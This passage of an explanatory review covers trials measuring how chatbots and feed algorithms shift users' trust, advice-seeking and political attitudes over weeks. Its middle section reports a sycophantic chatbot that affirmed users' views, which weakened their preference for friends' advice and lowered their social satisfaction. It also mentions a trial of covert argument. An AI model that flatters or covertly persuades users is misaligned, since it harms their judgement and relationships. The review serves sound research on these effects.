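The way the trials measured change may also have affected the results. The researchers asked people to talk to an AI about their lives every day for a month, then asked whom they would like to talk to about their lives. Some participants may have given answers that fitted what they had just been doing.

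The trial of covert argument also suggests that people come to think better of a chatbot by using it. During the first four weeks, before any argument about basic income, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. This stage had no comparison group, and people who disliked the chatbot may have stopped answering. Still, both trials are consistent with the idea that an assistant changes people's opinions of itself more easily than their other opinions.

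### Repetition and personalisation

An assistant could influence users more by tailoring its replies to them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile from a long survey completed beforehand.

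Repetition had a clearer effect than personalisation. With each session, people felt 0.15 points closer to the chatbot and rated it 0.14 points more competent and more useful. These trends didn't detectably differ between the groups. After the five days, people also rated sharing intimate information with an AI 0.74 points more acceptable, and seeking friendship from one 0.47 points more acceptable.

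These changes can't all be attributed to the chatbot. Every group used one, so the trial can't show how the answers would have changed if people had only filled in the questionnaire each day. The randomised comparisons between groups avoid this problem, and some of their results may be surprising. After the study, people in both personalised groups found it slightly less acceptable to seek advice from chatbots than people in the non-personalised group did.

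Memory did seem to affect one habit, disclosing personal details. The number of details people disclosed rose by about 0.25 per session when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and by 0.16 when it didn't, but people's own reports of how much they had disclosed showed no such difference. This was one of many exploratory results, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, counting disclosures in the text would reveal a change that people didn't notice in themselves.

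In the first session, people in both personalised groups were already less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 and 0.39 points, even though the version with memory had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' different instructions may explain this. Later differences between the groups could also come partly from the instructions rather than the personal information.

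### When only one trend is significant

A three-week trial of flattering AI illustrates a statistical error that is easy to make in studies of drift. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a chatbot that challenged them, a neutral chatbot or no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal questions with it every other day.

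People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) in the affirming group than in the neutral group. The affirming group was also 0.20 SD less satisfied with its social interactions, though it spent about as much time with other people. The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted without clearly growing, so it looks more like a single lasting shift than drift. But people felt increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster in the affirming group, even though the chatbots remembered nothing between conversations.

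*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the messages of 1,015 people from this trial to measure how often they asked the AI to supply a judgement or decision instead of helping them reach one. "What should my fitness goals be?" is such a request, while "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is not. These requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The table shows how the share changed over the three weeks.

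| Chatbot | Correlation with session number | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that people's habit of handing decisions to an AI grew faster with one chatbot than with another. Only the affirming chatbot's trend was significant at the 5% level, but a direct test of whether the trends differed between the chatbots gave a p-value of 0.990.

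It is a mistake to conclude that two results differ because one is significant and the other is not. Suppose a taste rises by 0.10 SD in one group and by 0.07 SD in another, each with a standard error of 0.045. The first rise is 2.2 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.6, so only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 0.03 SD, with a standard error of 0.064, so it is less than half a standard error from zero.

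A significant trend in one group shows that its members' preferences drifted, but not that their chatbot caused the drift. Only the difference between the groups' trends estimates one chatbot's effect compared with another's. A p-value of 0.990 for that difference doesn't prove that the trends were identical, since a small study can miss a real difference.

The overall shares differ by more than chance would explain, so the chatbots' behaviour affected how people asked. Flattery alone can't be the reason, because the challenging chatbot had as large an effect as the affirming one.

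Cheng and colleagues also followed the habit over a much longer period, using 140,834 messages that 52 people sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, the odds that someone asked the AI for a judgement or decision rose by 40% a year. Someone who did so in 50% of their personal questions would do so in about 58% a year later. The estimate is based only on changes within each person, so new users can't explain the rise.

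Without a comparison group, though, this is evidence that the habit changed, but not of why. The models improved greatly in those years, and people may reasonably have begun to trust them with more. The study of ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts could compare those words with other words, but no similar comparison is possible with these logs. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly identified their most common kind of personal request.

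### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the experimenters paid US users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The trial was completed by 4,965 people, roughly a quarter of whom had used the chronological feed beforehand.

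Switching the algorithm on for people who had been on the chronological feed moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 SD towards conservative positions (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off for people who had been on the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect. The table gives some of the separate measures.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
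|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm off therefore didn't undo its apparent effect, but the trial switched it on for one group and off for another, never both for the same person. Many people in the second group may have used the algorithm for years. The first group had turned down X's default setting in favor of the chronological feed, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from people who accepted the default.

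Comparing a significant effect with a non-significant one also requires the direct test described above. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. A rough test of whether they do, based on the published differences, gives p-values of 0.015 for policy priorities, 0.04 for views of Ukraine's president and 0.10 for the Trump investigations. The evidence that the effects are unequal is reasonable, but weaker than the headline results suggest.

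Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it kept showing the activists' posts. Some of the influence may therefore persist in the list of followed accounts, whether or not it also persists in the user's mind. Experimenters could separate the two by restoring the original list for a random half of the people who switch the algorithm off.

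On the three attitude measures, people who had switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along. An algorithm that shifts people's attitudes within a few weeks and then has no further effect would produce this pattern. Researchers who studied only existing users would then find no further change and could wrongly conclude that the feed had never had an effect. The similarity might also be a coincidence, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

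The trial measured political attitudes and the habit of following accounts. It found no effect in either direction on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the experimenters works, suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### Short sessions on a copy of YouTube

Experiments on video recommendations have found little effect on opinions, but they were much shorter. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site and varied how partisan its recommendations were. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

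In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for only 23 minutes on average. In the mere exposure example from the first section, five videos would move the user's taste by 0.006 and 300 would move it by 0.27. A trial that found no effect after five videos could be accurate and still reveal little about the effect of 300. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations doesn't make people more extreme, but they can't show whether months of such recommendations would.

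### Taste in music and film

None of these trials measured cultural taste, although recommenders choose much of the music and film that people encounter. Long randomised trials that measure taste seem scarce, and the MovieLens and Netflix experiments did not measure taste itself.

Measuring political attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring cultural taste. People often have reasons for their political opinions and hear opposing arguments from others, but they may have no reason to resist liking a new kind of music. Taste could therefore drift more easily than political opinion, or listeners could tire of the new music and return to old favourites. A streaming service that already keeps a holdout group could start to test this by asking people inside and outside the group to rate the same short clips once or twice a year.
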